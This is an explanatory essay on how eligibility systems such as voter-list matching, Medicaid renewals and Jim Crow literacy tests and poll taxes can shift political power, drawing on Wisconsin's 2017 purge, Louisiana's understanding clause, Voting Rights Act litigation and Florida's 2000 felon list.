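# Automated eligibility decisions as a quiet means of entrenching political power

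## How an eligibility system can change who holds power

An eligibility system is the combination of rules, data, software and staff used to decide whether a person may vote, receive a benefit, or hold a licence or credential. Modern states run many of these systems. Election offices remove from voter lists people who have died or moved, welfare agencies recheck claimants' incomes, and licensing boards renew or withdraw taxi drivers' permits. Clerks once did this work with paper files. Computers now do much of the comparing and sorting, and in some agencies software also issues the decision without an official reviewing the case.

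Most of this is routine administration, but it bears on political power because the people who write the rules, or appoint those who do, often have an interest in the next election. An incumbent would gain an advantage without banning anyone if his opponents' supporters dropped off the voter list slightly more often than his own. American literacy tests, which did not mention race, are an old precedent. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) describes a wider shift since the Cold War from coups and ballot-stuffing to gradual changes through legal channels, including "hampering voter registration". *Stealth Authoritarianism* (Varol, 2015) and *Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele, 2018) likewise describe leaders who entrench themselves with ordinary-looking laws.

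### One voter's record, step by step

*The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (Huber, Meredith and colleagues, 2021) traces Wisconsin's 2017 check of its voter list from the computer match to the polling place. A voter in Milwaukee might be on the list at her home address and then register a car at her business address, which would leave two state files with different addresses for her.

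The Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a non-profit governed by its member states, compares such files. It matched Wisconsin's voter list against motor-vehicle records, other member states' registrations and the postal service's change-of-address file. Matching can go wrong when the records belong to different people, a real risk with the postal file, which has no dates of birth. It can also go wrong when the records belong to one person but the newer address is a holiday home, a child's college or, as in this case, an office.

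Someone also has to set the threshold, which is how much records must disagree before the difference counts as a move. Wisconsin's election staff later found that two spellings of a street name, or a post office box in one of the files, had been enough. In a system that scores people, such as a benefits agency's fraud model, the threshold is a number, and everyone who scores above it goes to an investigator. A record that crosses the threshold gets a flag, which marks it as doubtful and means that someone must check or prove it.

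ERIC flagged 341,855 Wisconsin registrations in October 2017. The state's election commission then sent each of these voters a postcard asking them to confirm their address. They had 30 days to respond, according to *How Wisconsin Voter Purge Targets Black Voters* by Demos, an advocacy group critical of the removals. Only 6,153 people confirmed that they were still eligible at the same address. The commission took the other 335,702 off the rolls.

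The last part of the system lets people regain eligibility through an appeal, a correction or a fresh application. Wisconsin allows registration on election day, so the voter in the example could have signed up again at the polling place, though it would have taken extra time. After a number of people in her position turned up at the February 2018 primary, the commission restored 12,133 registrations. For later elections that year, it printed separate poll books of suspected movers, which voters could sign to certify that they still lived at their old address. Those books made the research possible, since ERIC's membership agreement bars states from disclosing the flagged names. Huber and colleagues estimated that at least 4% of the people in the books voted in 2018 from the address they had supposedly left. The true error rate is higher, because the estimate doesn't count people who stayed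 at their address but did not vote.

### Two kinds of error

Striking off the Milwaukee voter is a false rejection, because an eligible person loses her place on the list. Keeping a man on the list who moved to Ohio years ago is a false acceptance. With a given set of data, an agency can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. If it treats every odd spelling as a move, it flags more people who have left, but also more who have not. If it waits for an exact match on name, date of birth and part of a social security number, it wrongly flags fewer residents but leaves more outdated entries. Better data can reduce both errors at once, as when Wisconsin's staff picked out cases in which one file just lacked a flat number, but some of each will remain. Leaving the list alone is not a solution either, because by one estimate that Huber and colleagues cite, up to one in eight American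 registrations is out of date. In their own data, most of ERIC's flags were right.

A little algebra shows what the choice of threshold involves. Let *p* be the probability that an entry is ineligible, *R* the harm of removing an eligible person and *A* the harm of leaving an ineligible one. Removing the entry carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*R*, and keeping it carries *pA*. Removal is therefore the lesser harm when

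*p* > *R* / (*R* + *A*).

Data can help estimate *p* but cannot settle how bad one error is compared with the other. In *Administrative Burden*, Herd and Moynihan (2018) ask whether it is justifiable to lose one eligible person for each case of fraud prevented, or ten, or a hundred. A legislator who would accept ten is treating *A* as ten times *R*, and should remove anyone with more than a 9% chance of being ineligible. A colleague who thinks wrongful removal is ten times worse than leaving an ineligible person on the list should wait for 91%. Both could say in good faith that they want an accurate list. The threshold is therefore a political choice even when nobody intends harm, and an engineer who keeps the default setting has also made that choice.

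Agencies also choose which errors to look for. According to an article in The Conversation, software finds odd entries in an existing list more easily than it finds people missing from it, so automated checking tends to produce more challenges to registered voters than invitations to register. Agencies can avoid this imbalance by looking for missing people too. ERIC also gives its members lists of residents who are probably eligible but unregistered, and when Pennsylvania wrote to such people, their registration rate rose by about one percentage point.

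### Administrative burden and the burden of proof

Administrative burden is the time, knowledge, money and stress that a procedure demands of a person. Herd and Moynihan divide it into learning costs (finding out what the rules are), compliance costs (forms, documents, queues) and psychological costs such as stigma and loss of autonomy. The state can choose who does the work of establishing eligibility. It can take a woman's word that she is a citizen, have its staff look her up in a database, or make her produce a document that proves it. The number of people who get through may be very different under each method, even though the legal requirement is the same.

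A flag followed by a notice moves that work to the citizen. The agency had presumed that she belonged on the list, but now she must prove it by a deadline, and not replying counts against her. Failure to reply is poor evidence of ineligibility. Some recipients took Wisconsin's postcards for junk mail or a scam, and others said the cards never came. The post office returned 83,743 cards as undeliverable, which at least suggests a move, while the remaining 251,959 registrants simply did not respond. The commission removed both groups. It later restored 12,133 registrations, and roughly 9,000 more people voted from their flagged address, which makes some 21,000 probable residents who had never answered. Only 6,153 residents had answered, so fewer than one in four of those who could be identified replied to the card.

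Benefit renewals work in much the same way, on a far larger scale. Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. States largely stopped removing people from it during the pandemic, but from 2023 they had to recheck nearly everyone. According to *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, a state first tries to confirm eligibility from data it already holds. If that isn't enough, it asks the enrollee for information, and if no reply arrives in time, it ends the coverage. Officials call this a procedural disenrollment, and it removes both eligible and ineligible people.

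By September 2024, states had completed 89 million Medicaid eligibility reviews and ended coverage for 26.8 million people. The health policy organisation KFF found, in *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*, that 69% of those who lost coverage did so for paperwork or procedural reasons. Of those who kept it, 61% were renewed automatically using existing data, so they had no form to fill in. The share of reviews that ended coverage ranged from 8% in one state to 53% in another. Differences in population and policy explain some of that range, so it does not measure only the burden of the renewal process.

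Officials can also change deadlines. Wisconsin's elections commission decided to give people on its 2019 list of suspected movers until after the 2020 election to respond, and a conservative law firm sued to stop it. According to the public broadcaster WPR, about 7% of the 232,579 people on that list reported that they had not moved, compared with just under 2% of those on the 2017 list. The longer deadline may have helped, though the two lists differed and nobody has isolated its effect. Few voters follow such disputes. Herd and Moynihan argue that administrative burdens attract little notice because outsiders find the details opaque, administrators control them, and they look neutral.

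### From an uneven rule to continued control

For an eligibility system to keep a government in office, several things have to happen in sequence. The first is a facially neutral rule, one that names no group but burdens one more than others. Varol gives the example of Zimbabwe, where Robert Mugabe's government required urban residents, many of whom opposed him, to prove where they lived before they could register for the 2002 presidential election. The usual proof was a utility bill, which thousands of people could not show because they lodged with relatives or had no electricity or running water. A government can get a similar result by making voting easier for its supporters. Senegal, for example, set up polling stations in American and French cities, where its expatriates tended to favour the incumbents.

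The rule must then flag some groups more often than others. Among Wisconsin registrants flagged in the poll books as having moved, about 6.5% of minority registrants voted from their supposedly old address, against 2.7% of white registrants. Controlling for shared buildings and shared surnames, which Huber and colleagues had expected to explain the gap, left it almost unchanged. They now suspect frequent moves, which make it harder to tell which address is the latest. If so, a history of moving acts as a proxy for race, a trait the matching did not use.

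Drop-out is then uneven, because people with little time, money or help are less likely to get through the process. Before the Medicaid reviews, the federal government forecast that 52% of the Latino people who lost coverage would still be eligible, compared with 40% of the white non-Latino people who lost it. The forecast does not separate missed letters from other causes.

The people who drop out must also lean to one side, and in the case of voting they must have been going to vote. These conditions remove much of the effect. Take two imaginary districts with 100,000 eligible voters each. The system wrongly flags 2% of voters in the first and 1% in the second, three-quarters of those flagged never get the error corrected, and 60% would otherwise have voted. The districts lose 900 and 450 votes. If the first splits 70 to 30 for the opposition and the second 70 to 30 for the government,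 the opposition loses 765 votes and the government 585. The first district's doubled error rate therefore shifts the combined margin by 180 votes out of 120,000, enough to matter only in a very close race. Real effects may be larger or smaller.

Finally, the winners must keep control of the rule. An independent commission, a court or a national statute can prevent this. The result is then unfair, but it isn't entrenchment, which requires an advantage that sustains itself. No single case above documents the whole sequence. In Wisconsin, researchers carefully measured how many voters were flagged and how many did not respond, but not which party gained. In Zimbabwe, the ruler had a plain motive and the rule hurt his opponents, but there is no count of the votes they lost because of it.

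### The direct route and the indirect one

Eligibility decisions affect political power most directly through voter registration. A person found ineligible loses the vote itself, and researchers can look for the loss in voter files after the next election. Decisions about benefits, licences and credentials affect power indirectly. A shopkeeper without a trading licence has less money to give to a party, and a mother sorting out her children's health cover has less time to campaign for one. But either might also blame the government and turn out to vote against it, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

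An eligibility system can also entrench power indirectly, without refusing anyone. Recanati (2024) reports in *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms* that Venezuelans need a "homeland" identity card to draw state benefits, and that the government also uses the card to track their voting history and social media activity. Someone who suspects that the benefit depends on loyalty may conform before any official rejects a claim, so counting false rejections would not detect the effect. Governments have traditionally needed many officials to cooperate in order to enforce licensing and inspection rules selectively. Peterson (2026) argues in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that language models could weaken this constraint.

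Credentials can link the two routes, even when their effects are years apart. In 2010 Texas's health department stopped accepting a common Mexican identity card, which made it harder for Mexican parents to get birth certificates for children born in the state. Herd and Moynihan note that a child without a birth certificate can hardly prove American citizenship. An election office may require that proof when the child registers to vote at 18.

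### Deliberate design, tolerated error and accident

Lopsided results can arise in three ways. Officials may have chosen a rule, data source or threshold because of the people it would exclude (deliberate design). They may not have intended the effect, but learned of it and let it continue (tolerated error). Or they may have neither intended it nor known about it (accident). Removal rates by race or district could look the same in all three cases, so other evidence is needed to distinguish them.

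The best evidence of deliberate design is a document. American immigration law in the 1930s allowed German Jews to immigrate within a quota for Germany if they could show means of support. But according to Herd and Moynihan, the State Department directed its consuls in Germany as early as 1930 to issue no more than 10% of the visas the quota allowed, and in 1940 Breckinridge Long, an assistant secretary of state, wrote a memo on how to obstruct visas. Without such a document, investigators have to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as exemptions that cover the government's supporters, a change shortly before an election, or the rejection of a gentler method that would have caught the same fraud. Herd and Moynihan also think it is fair to infer a hidden aim when a burden does nothing to achieve its stated one. That is weaker evidence than a memo, because governments also adopt useless rules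 out of habit. Bermeo warns that a bad purpose is often hard to prove because established democracies change their election laws all the time.

To judge whether officials tolerated an error, an investigator mostly needs to know when they saw the error figures, whether they had a remedy available, and what they did next. Wisconsin's commission does fairly well on this test. It restored registrations within weeks of the trouble at the February primary, kept the remaining names available at the polls, and planned a slower process for the next list. Huber and colleagues expressly do not suggest that anyone targeted minority voters. A commission that saw the same figures and repeated the 2017 procedure unchanged would be harder to excuse.

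When an eligibility system excludes people by accident, someone can usually find the fault that caused it, and who is excluded depends on that fault rather than on how their area votes. Nevada ran its automatic Medicaid renewals by household when it should have assessed each person separately. By September 2023, more than 100,000 people had lost coverage through that process, the Northern Plains Independent reported, including children who still qualified though their parents did not. If Nevada's officials had understood the fault and left it in place, the later removals would have been tolerated error rather than an accident.

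## 1890 to 1965: literacy tests, poll taxes and the registrar's discretion

The American South has a record of neutral-looking rules that runs from their drafting to their effect on who governed, which the Wisconsin and Zimbabwe cases lack. Since 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution has forbidden states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Black men voted in large numbers after the Civil War, mostly for the Republicans. *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu 2012) reports that about 75% of those eligible turned out in Louisiana in 1876, and 78% in South Carolina. By 1877 white Democrats had taken back every Southern state government, with the help of violence and fraud, but they still faced competition in elections. Republicans and independents won between a third and a half of the vote for governor in the 1880s.

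Southern Democrats in the Senate blocked an 1890 bill that would have increased federal supervision of elections. Mississippi began restricting the vote by law that same year, and by 1908 the other ten states of the former Confederacy had done the same. Turnout in the South was above 60% in the 1888 presidential election. From 1904 to 1948 it averaged under 26%, compared with 67% in the rest of the country, as Gray and Jenkins report in *Estimating Disenfranchisement in US Elections, 1870–1970* (2024).

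### How the devices worked

A poll tax was a flat annual fee that a citizen had to pay to vote. All eleven states charged one at some point, and it was one or two dollars, roughly $30 to $60 in 2022 money. That was a lot for a sharecropper, who farmed another man's land for a share of the crop and rarely had cash. He had to pay months ahead, sometimes a year before the election, and still have the receipt when he came to vote. In some states the unpaid tax accumulated, so a man who had missed several years had to pay off the whole debt first.

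Seven of the states also adopted literacy tests. Georgia's required an applicant to read and write any paragraph of the state or federal constitution. Louisiana's 1898 constitution, excerpted on the teaching site History Matters, required each man to write an application in front of the registration officer, without help or notes. He could write in English or his mother tongue, and had to include the "essential facts" about his eligibility. A man who could not write could register instead if he owned property assessed at $300 or more.

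These rules would have excluded many poor white men too, so Louisiana added a grandfather clause. It exempted any man who had been entitled to vote on or before 1 January 1867, along with his sons and grandsons. The date was a proxy for race, because Congress did not make the Southern states enfranchise Black men until later that year. Men had to claim the exemption before 1 September 1898. The number of Black voters in Louisiana fell from 130,344 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904, according to 64 Parishes, a Louisiana history and culture magazine. But many poor white men never used the exemption, and white registration fell by 40% in two years, according to *How Louisiana Disenfranchised Black Voters for Over a Century* by Democracy Docket, a news site that sides with the Democrats.

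The Supreme Court ruled against grandfather clauses in 1915. Louisiana responded in 1921 by adopting an understanding clause, as other Southern states already had. Applicants had to give a "reasonable interpretation" of a section of the state or federal constitution. The registrar could read the section aloud to an applicant who could not read, so an illiterate white man could still register if the registrar was willing to pass him.

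### Where the discretion lay

The understanding clause let a registrar choose the passage and made him the sole judge of the answer. In *United States v. State of Louisiana* (1963), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana gave two examples of passages he might choose. One was a sentence on the power of judges to issue "writs of mandamus, certiorari, prohibition, quo warranto", orders that few people outside the courts had heard of. The other concerned every person's natural right to worship God as conscience dictates.

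The sentence on worship looks easy, but the judges thought it the harder of the two to interpret as constitutional law. A registrar who wanted an applicant to pass could ask about worship and accept a rough paraphrase. If he wanted the next applicant to fail, he could ask about the writs, or ask about worship again and reject anything short of a lawyer's account of religious freedom. Louisiana's constitution set no objective standard for a right answer, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse notes in its account of *United States v. State of Louisiana*, so rejected applicants had little basis for an appeal.

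Most of the parishes (Louisiana's counties) that enforced the interpretation clause did so only between 1955 and 1965, more than thirty years after its adoption. Until the 1940s, Southern Democrats used a simpler method, keeping Black voters out of their party's primaries, which decided elections in a one-party state. The Supreme Court ended these white primaries in 1944 and ruled against segregated schools ten years later. Local segregationist groups called citizens' councils then challenged the registrations of thousands of Black voters, and registrars removed those voters from the rolls. From October 1956, registrars in 21 parishes applied the interpretation test strictly, and only to Black applicants.

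Other vague rules served the same purpose. Louisiana required applicants to prove their identity "to the satisfaction of the registrar". According to the Clearinghouse's page on *United States v. Manning*, the federal government alleged in 1961 that the registrar in East Carroll Parish applied this rule by accepting only people he "knew", and that no Black person had registered there since 1922. Registrars had little reason to be lenient. Outside New Orleans, each parish's governing body appointed its registrar, and a state board could dismiss registrars at will.

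In *Suppressing Black Votes*, Keele, Cubbison and White (2021) measured the effect of this discretion. They assembled Louisiana's registration records from the 1870s to the present and compared parishes that used the understanding clause with those that did not. Where registrars used the clause, Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points, with little effect on white registration. In the other parishes, Black registration held roughly steady or rose, according to Democracy Docket's summary of the study.

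The comparison is imperfect because parishes that enforced the clause had larger Black populations, so white officials there had more to lose and may have applied other pressures as well. Purges of existing voters in the same years could also account for part of the drop. But white registration barely changed under the same clause and the same officials, which would be unlikely if the clause had worked as a test of knowledge, since many white residents of the state were poorly schooled. Black registration in the parishes that enforced the clause also rose by about 30% after Congress suspended the test in 1965. The wording of the clause cannot explain this pattern unless the registrars' choices are also taken into account.

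### What the laws did to votes and schools

For the earlier period, from 1870 to 1920, Naidu compared neighbouring counties on either side of a state line. These counties usually grew the same crops, hired from the same pool of workers and had similar racial attitudes. If one state adopted a poll tax or literacy test before the other, a gap that then opened between the two counties was probably due to the law. Naidu measured changes over time, so a county whose turnout had always been lower than its neighbour's would not distort the result.

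Each additional poll tax or literacy test lowered turnout by between 8% and 22%, with the smallest fall in presidential elections and the largest in elections for governor. The Democratic share of the vote rose by roughly 1% to 7%, again with the largest gains in races for governor. Naidu found no sign that turnout in the paired counties had been diverging before the laws. As a further check, he matched each border county with a neighbour in its own state and treated the neighbour as if it had no such law. He found no effect, as expected, because both counties were under the same law. His method cannot fully separate the effect of the laws from that of an unusually harsh sheriff or registrar, whose authority also ended at the county line.

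The Democrats' vote share rose by less than turnout fell, which suggests that the laws also removed some of their own supporters. The imaginary two-district example earlier showed the same leakage, but it mattered less here because the laws excluded so many people.

Taking the vote from Black citizens can reinforce itself through the schools. Naidu found that after a state adopted one of the laws, the number of teachers per child in Black schools fell by 10% to 23%, while white schools saw no significant change. Parents who could not vote had little influence over the officials who set school budgets, and their children were then probably less likely to pass a literacy test, though Naidu did not measure that effect. He also found that the value of farmland rose by about 3.5% an acre and that the Black population fell by 4%. From those figures he calculated that Black workers lost the equivalent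 of at least 15% of their annual income and that landowners gained 12%. These two estimates depend on a model of the Southern economy, so they are less certain than the counts of votes and teachers.

### The dispute over laws, violence and fraud

Historians disagree about how much these laws reduced voting. V. O. Key argued in 1949 that most Black Southerners and many poor whites had already stopped voting, so the laws largely confirmed an exclusion that force and fraud had achieved. J. Morgan Kousser replied in 1974 that opposition had survived the end of Reconstruction, the period of federal control after the Civil War, and that the laws ended it. Naidu's results support Kousser's view.

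*Disenfranchisement*, a draft paper by Jones, Troesken and Walsh (2024), comes closer to Key's view. It tests whether turnout fell further in heavily Black counties than in mostly white ones after a state passed a restrictive law, using states without such laws as the comparison. It also separates poll taxes and literacy tests from earlier laws about the ballot itself. Some of these made voters sort separate ballots for each office into as many as eight boxes, and one mistake invalidated all of a voter's votes. Others introduced a secret ballot without party symbols and banned anyone from helping a voter read it. The paper estimates that the ballot laws cut Black turnout by 5 to 10 percentage points, and that poll taxes and literacy tests cut it by 1 to 3 points or had no detectable effect.

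On this account, the later laws still mattered because they made the opposition's exclusion hard to undo. Poll taxes and literacy tests generally required changes to state constitutions, which needed far more votes than an ordinary statute. Democrats could assemble those votes only after they had weakened the opposition by other means. By then, according to this account, few Black voters were left for the poll tax to remove.

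The studies still conflict. Naidu found that the secret ballot had no effect on turnout once he controlled for poll taxes and literacy tests. Part of the difference may come from the multi-box laws, which Jones and colleagues count with the ballot laws. Timing is also a problem in Mississippi, where the secret ballot and poll tax both date from 1891 and the literacy test from 1892. No statistical method can separate their effects there with much confidence.

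Both sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. The eight-box rule did not mention race either, so they disagree partly about which neutrally worded rules mattered most. Nobody disputes that earlier violence helped make disenfranchisement by law possible. Jones and colleagues roughly calculated that about four and a half years of informal pressure reduced Black turnout as much as passing a law did, though they hesitate to take the figure literally. We can therefore infer little from the Southern laws about what similar wording would do in a peaceful state with competitive elections and independent courts. Modern voting rules have generally had much smaller effects.

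Gray and Jenkins studied elections for president and governor in every state from 1870 to 1970. In the South, poll taxes were associated with turnout about 18 percentage points lower, and literacy tests with a further drop of about 8 points. In their state-level data, the effect of literacy tests did not grow with the Black share of the population. Gray and Jenkins suggest that poll taxes and bans on voting by former prisoners had already disenfranchised most Black voters, and that the tests therefore excluded mainly poor whites, such as supporters of the Populists, a party of indebted farmers.

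The idea that literacy tests mainly affected poor whites is plausible for some places but not established for the South as a whole. Within states, the fall in turnout that accompanied the tests was concentrated almost entirely in counties with large Black populations. State averages can hide this pattern, so the county figures deserve more weight, although they cover only presidential elections.

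Several northern and western states also had literacy tests, but Gray and Jenkins found that these changed turnout by less than one percentage point. Part of the reason for the contrast is that nearly everyone there could read and officials applied the tests weakly.

### Why the courts failed for decades

In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court accepted that officials could violate the Constitution by applying a fair-looking law unequally. In *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898), Henry Williams, a Black man whom a Mississippi jury had convicted of murder, objected that the state chose jurors from its voters and kept Black men from voting. The justices answered that the voting rules did not mention race, and that Williams had shown only that officials could abuse them, not that they had. Actual abuse was hard to prove when a registrar kept no record of why he failed people.

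Five years later, Jackson Giles brought a broader complaint on behalf of himself and more than 5,000 other Black residents of Montgomery County, Alabama. He alleged that the state's whole registration scheme was a fraud. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the Court denied him relief. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if the scheme was as fraudulent as Giles claimed, adding his name to the list would only make the Court a party to it. Holmes also doubted that a court could enforce political rights against the white population of a state. He told Giles to look to the state or to Congress, but without a vote Giles had little influence over either.

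Later cases went better for Black voters, but progress was slow and uneven. A federal court struck down Alabama's understanding clause in 1949, after looking at why lawmakers had adopted it. In 1958 another federal court upheld Mississippi's, partly because the plaintiff had not shown a purpose to discriminate. In 1960 the Supreme Court was willing to infer purpose from effect alone, but the facts were unusually stark. Alabama had redrawn the town of Tuskegee from a square into a 28-sided figure that left out all but four or five of its 400 Black voters.

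In 1963, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ruled against the state's interpretation test, which had stood in that form for 42 years. The court called it a "sophisticated scheme to disfranchise Negroes" with no rational connection to measuring literacy. Louisiana had by then adopted a new citizenship test, which the court also blocked in some parishes.

### What the Voting Rights Act changed

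In the Voting Rights Act of 1965, Congress relied on registration and turnout figures so that nobody had to prove a particular registrar's motive. The Act's special rules applied to any state or county that had used a literacy test or similar device in November 1964 and where fewer than half of voting-age residents had registered or had voted in that year's presidential election.

The Act suspended the tests in these places and allowed federal examiners to register voters. Because Louisiana had kept replacing one test with another, the Act also required advance approval, or preclearance, of any change in voting rules there and in the other covered places. Before a new rule could take effect, the state had to satisfy the US attorney general or a federal court in Washington that the rule had neither the purpose nor the effect of discriminating by race. This put the burden of proof on the state,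 which previously could use a new rule for years while its opponents gathered evidence.

Congress extended the ban on literacy tests to the whole country in 1970. A constitutional amendment banned poll taxes in federal elections in 1964, and the Supreme Court struck them down in all other elections in 1966.

Registration rose fast. The US Commission on Civil Rights put the share of Black adults registered in Mississippi at about 7% before the Act and 60% in 1967. In Louisiana it went from about 32% to 59%. Turnout across the South rose from 41% in 1960 to 51% in 1968. The end of the tests contributed to these increases, as did civil rights groups' registration drives and the end of the poll tax in the same years.

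Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act bans racial discrimination in voting rules nationwide. In 1980 four Supreme Court justices read it as covering only deliberate discrimination. Two years later Congress amended it to add the "results test", which made a rule potentially illegal if it left a racial group with less opportunity than others to take part and elect its preferred candidates. Judges had to consider all the circumstances but did not need proof of intent. In principle the test covered errors that officials tolerated as well as rules they designed to discriminate, though unequal numbers alone did not prove a violation.

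### The protections in 2026

Much of this no longer works as Congress designed it. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed advance approval, reasoning that it relied on decades-old conditions. The approval procedure remains law but has since applied almost nowhere. In *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), the Court made it harder to challenge everyday voting rules under section 2. It told judges to consider the size of the burden, the other ways of voting a state offered, and the state's interest in preventing fraud.

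The largest change to section 2 came on 29 April 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). It ruled six to three that a district map violates section 2 only if the evidence supports a "strong inference" of intentional racial discrimination. Challengers can show this without an admission from the state. The majority gave the example of a state whose own criteria would produce many maps with districts where a minority group forms the majority, but which rejects all of them without a legitimate reason. Challengers must also separate race from party, so if a state says it drew a map to help the party in power, they have to rule out that explanation. Older discrimination now counts for much less as evidence.

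Under this ruling, the wish to keep one's party in office, a motive for entrenchment, becomes a defence. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that a state would now need to do little more than announce a partisan aim, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026). The law professor Pamela Karlan argues in *Bang, Bang, Bang* (2026) that the ruling kills off the Voting Rights Act. The majority argues that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids only purposeful discrimination, so Congress cannot use its enforcement power to forbid more.

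*Callais* concerned district maps, not registration or list maintenance, but its reasoning about the Fifteenth Amendment may not be limited to maps. The decision left open how far the results test still protects voters from an uneven eligibility rule. It is also unclear who may bring such cases. In May 2026 the Court sent two disputes over that question back to lower courts to reconsider in light of *Callais* (Bomboy, 2026, *The next major challenge to the Voting Rights Act*). The bans on literacy tests and poll taxes remain, as does the constitutional ban on deliberate racial discrimination. A 1993 federal law also limits how states remove people from voter lists.

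### Features of a suppressive criterion

Many legitimate rules burden one group more than another, and some leave a good deal to an official's judgement. The Southern rules did more than that. The record supports seven warning signs, which carry most weight when several occur together:

1. The rule tests for something that tracks political support, such as cash, schooling or a grandfather's right to vote.
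2. The standard is vague enough for an official to pass or fail the same person, and the official need not give reasons.
3. People whom the government wants to keep have a way round the rule, through a written exemption or lenient enforcement.
4. The citizen must act early, repeatedly or without help, and one missed step means exclusion.
5. The officials who apply the rule owe their jobs to people who benefit from it.
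6. The rule does little for its stated purpose, as when a test of literacy turns on constitutional law.
7. Lawmakers replace or revive the rule after losing it. Arkansas lost its poll tax in a federal court in 1905 and had it back in force for the election of 1910.

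## 1993 to 2021: voter lists checked by computer matching

After literacy tests ended, American disputes over registration turned increasingly to the names already on voter lists. The main federal law on these lists is the National Voter Registration Act of 1993, which Congress passed after finding that unfair registration procedures lower turnout and particularly harm some groups, including racial minorities. Critics of the law worried more about fraud, which was also President George H. W. Bush's reason for vetoing a similar bill in 1992, as Adams recounts in *A Primer on "Motor Voter"* (2014).

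### What the 1993 Act requires

The Act lets people register to vote when they apply for a driving licence, at offices that provide public assistance or serve people with disabilities, or by post on a federal form.

States must also make a "reasonable effort" to remove people who have died or moved away. Their programmes must be uniform, non-discriminatory and consistent with the Voting Rights Act, and they may not remove anyone merely for not voting. If a voter seems to have moved out of the area, the election office sends her a card. It can remove her at once if she confirms the move in writing. If she doesn't reply, she can still vote, and she loses her registration only if she hasn't voted by the time two more federal general elections have passed.

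States must finish any systematic removals at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election. That gives voters wrongly removed by computer matching some time to find out and register again. Officials may still remove individual voters during those 90 days based on information about that particular person, and citizenship checks have since led to disputes over which removals are systematic and which are individual.

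These protections mainly cover people who appear to have moved. According to the Department of Justice's *NVRA List Maintenance Guidance* (2024, updated October 2026), a state may remove someone for a criminal conviction even within the 90-day period. Six states, including Wisconsin, may be exempt from the entire Act because in 1994 they either had no registration requirement or let people register on election day.

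A second law, the Help America Vote Act of 2002, required each state to keep a single computerised voter list. Applicants had to give a driving licence number or, if they had none, the last four digits of their social security number, and states had to check applications against motor-vehicle records. Computer matching therefore became a routine part of registering voters as well as removing them.

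### How matching works and why it misfires

A computer can compare two files only on fields that appear in both. A full social security number would settle most cases, but federal privacy law has limited its use in election offices, as Morse, Orey and Bautista explain in *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (2025). Across state lines, officials have often had to rely on first name, last name and date of birth. The software puts names into a standard form, compares the fields and reports a match if enough of them agree. It misses a match when a woman registers under her married name in one state and her maiden name in another, and it reports a false one when two people have the same name and date of birth.

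False matches are more common than most people would guess. Suppose that 10,000 people share a first and last name, and that their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, or 18,250 days. Any two of them have only a 1 in 18,250 chance of sharing a birth date, but there are a great many pairs:

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000.

Dividing by 18,250 gives about 2,740 pairs with the same name and date of birth by chance. With 20,000 namesakes there are nearly 11,000, because doubling the number of people roughly quadruples the number of pairs. A match across many states therefore produces far more coincidences than a match within one.

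Real birth dates also cluster, which produces more chance matches. Names go in and out of fashion, so people who share a name tend to be of similar age. If the 10,000 namesakes had all been born within 25 years, about 5,480 pairs would share a birth date by chance. Women called June are often born in June, and many Josefinas are born on 19 March, the name's feast day.

*One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) used this reasoning to estimate how many Americans voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. The researchers counted the pairs of votes that shared a name and birth date, then subtracted the number expected by chance, allowing for how each name's popularity varies by birth year and season. They found 763,133 matching pairs among 104 million vote records with usable data, and estimated that 21,724 of these pairs were double votes. An earlier method that ignored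 changes in the popularity of names would have given an estimate of about 200,000.

The researchers' national estimate is one double vote for every 4,000 voters, which is probably too high because voting records contain errors. In 2004, the mother of Charles Jeter, a North Carolina legislator, signed the poll book beside his old South Carolina registration, and a television station later reported that he had voted in both states. When the researchers compared Philadelphia's poll books with its electronic records, they found that 1% of the registrations with no vote in the poll books had an electronic record of one. If that rate held nationally, the estimate would drop to about one in 13,000, and an error rate of 1.3% would account for nearly all the apparent double votes. The true number is small but uncertain, since Philadelphia may not be typical.

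### Florida's felon list of 2000

In 2000, Florida law barred anyone convicted of a felony from voting unless the governor and members of his cabinet restored their rights. In Miami's 1997 mayoral election, felons had voted and ballots had been cast in dead people's names. The legislature then ordered the state to hire a private company to check the voter list. The state hired Database Technologies (DBT).

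DBT wanted exact matches on first and middle names. State officials chose a looser rule, according to testimony in the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Voting Irregularities in Florida During the 2000 Presidential Election*. They accepted a 90% match on the last name and let first and middle names match in either order, so Deborah Ann could match Ann Deborah. (The Los Angeles Times, in *Florida Net Too Wide in Purge of Voter Rolls*, put the required match at 80%.) Before DBT's project manager warned of false matches, a lawyer for the state's elections division had written that the aim was to "capture more names that possibly aren't matches" and leave the final decision to the counties.

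The corrected list of May 2000 held 173,127 names, including 57,746 supposed felons. By then DBT had removed about 8,000 people whose offences in Texas were only misdemeanours. The company had tested its method the year before and found five errors in 6,760 records. But as the Commission describes it, the test measured how often the method missed people who belonged on the list, so it could not be used to estimate how many innocent people were on it.

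Florida's 67 county election supervisors then handled the flags differently, so a flag's effect on a voter still depended on the official who received it. Miami-Dade's supervisor wrote to people that he would remove them in 30 days unless he received information that they were eligible. Leon County's supervisor told voters that he did not know whether the list was accurate and offered to help clear things up. Madison County's supervisor decided not to use the list she received in June 2000. That March, a letter from the state police had wrongly called her a felon.

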